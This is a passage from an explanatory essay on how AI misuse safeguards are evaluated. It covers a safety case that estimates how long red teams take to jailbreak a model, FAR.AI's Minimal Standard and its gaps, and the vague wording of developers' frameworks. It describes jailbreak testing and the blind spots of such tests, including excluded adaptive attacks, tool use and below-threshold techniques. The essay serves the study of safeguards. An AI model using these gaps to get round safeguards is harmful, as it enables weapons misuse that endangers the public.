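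The main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year. This is a limit on an average, but the average is over possible attacks instead of prompts. The evidence starts with a measurement of attackers' effort:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team, a group of people who attack the system for the developer, tries to get answers. Graders score each answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests answered.
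3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. During the main test, the system only tells testers when it would have banned them, because real bans would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E, the time an attacker needs to get around the safeguards for a given number of requests.

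Several choices make the test harder on the safeguards than novices would be. The testers are experts, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. They can start with the easiest requests and use any jailbreak that a novice could find or buy. The developer has to reproduce its routine repairs realistically. In the example, it retrains both the model and its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also retrains them after every three successful requests, because experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

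Next, the developer estimates the annual risk:

risk = (attempts per year) · (damage per success) · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt,

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to continue. Experts estimate p for a world without the assistant and for one with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards then delay every step:

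p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t),

where E is the time needed to get around the safeguards for the requests made during t. The added risk, or uplift, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without any assistant. (The printed formula for the latter uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

As a made-up example, suppose ten novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without the assistant and a 10% chance with an unprotected one. If the safeguards take up 70 of those days, the novices get only as far as they would in 30 days with an unprotected assistant. Say this gives each a 1% chance. The assistant then adds 10 · (1% − 0.5%) = 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. Without safeguards, it would add 0.95 a year.

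The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and continues testing afterwards. If the risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts.

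The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one month starts when the developer discovers the problem, so the developer has about two months to discover it. A jailbreak that stays secret for longer would undermine the argument, and so would a harm that takes only a few days to carry out. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. This is probably too optimistic, since news of a working method could attract more people. Clymer and colleagues describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If developers respond to this uncertainty by choosing very pessimistic values, they may needlessly restrict harmless products. The model's main advantage is that critics and developers have to state which number they disagree about.

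A recent case shows how the argument could fail for reasons outside the formula. One of its claims is that the safeguards stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company seems both able and motivated to remove them. But *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own risk report disclosed an 11-month gap in protection. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number of chats suggests. Still, a red team that attacks only the public service wouldn't find a gap inside the company.

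In the other event, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This shows that a developer can detect some misuse. But a safety case that assumes novice attackers wouldn't cover scientists, who may need fewer answers and less time, and so might require different curves for both effort and success.

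### What the Minimal Standard covers

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires much less than a safety case. Timm and colleagues specify a collection of common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. A model should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered combination reliably elicits usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In FAR.AI's tests, "reliably" means on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

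Like FAR.AI's tests, the standard leaves out adaptive attacks. It does cover follow-up messages, as long as their text is fixed in advance.

Developers can meet the standard with defences that other companies already use, so a company whose model fails can't argue that nobody knows how to do better. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers, including filters on prompts and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activations, and training that gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's. For the same reason, failing is much stronger evidence than passing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says it held back some attacks.

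Passing doesn't even rule out the attacks the standard describes. If none of FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of the full pool could still be universal jailbreaks, at 95% confidence. That share is at least 300,000 combinations. The expert's combinations make the search more realistic, but they are also a tiny share of the total.

The 75% threshold leaves another gap. A technique that gets answers to 70% of the requests in every domain doesn't count as universal, and neither does one that works only on the most dangerous request. The tests also use ordinary chat, without the tools that let an AI agent act on its own. Because all the requests are harmful, a model that refused everything would pass.

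Other limitations could make a model look less safe than it is. The graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct or would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues don't expect this to change the ranking of the models, and cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably worse at their tasks. For chemistry and explosives, experts also disagreed somewhat about which requests were clearly harmful.

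The standard doesn't include estimates of how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, so it can't replace a safety case. But an outsider can apply the same test to every company's model without relying on the company's own estimates. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for the AI systems they buy.

### The wording of developers' own frameworks

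Several developers have published frameworks that describe when a dangerous model is safe enough to release. Their requirements are usually worded like an effort-bounded constraint or a limit on expected harm, but without the numbers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known types of chemical or biological weapons. Developers of such models should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", and a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

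None of these phrases comes with a number of hours, a success rate or a maximum increase in risk. For new types of weapons, the policy extends the requirement to well-resourced attackers. Its example, a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, suggests a budget, but the policy doesn't define "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" with a number either.

These are also recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to follow them but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Its own, more specific commitment is to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An outsider with access to both systems could test this by running the same attacks on each. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic asked whether safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, again without defining persistence.

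Anthropic has since set itself a more measurable goal for finding attacks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it wanted an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. This gives a rough unit of attacker effort, but it doesn't determine how many jailbreaks that much effort may find before the filters count as inadequate.

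Anthropic also made that comparison itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the company's new roadmaps and risk reports but notes that they "largely rely on self-reporting".

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis for managing its most serious risks. Like the main claim of the safety case, this standard directly addresses risk, but it sets no limit on expected harm and doesn't describe the attacker. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

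*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses similar language and also proposes safety cases. If a model can't provide dangerous help, the developer can base the case on tests of its abilities. Otherwise, the case has to show that safeguards make the risk of misuse "tolerably low". The phrase leaves open who has to tolerate the risk and how low it must be.

Two companies could therefore both call their safeguards sufficient even if one company's model withstands 10 hours of expert attack and the other's withstands 1,000. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.
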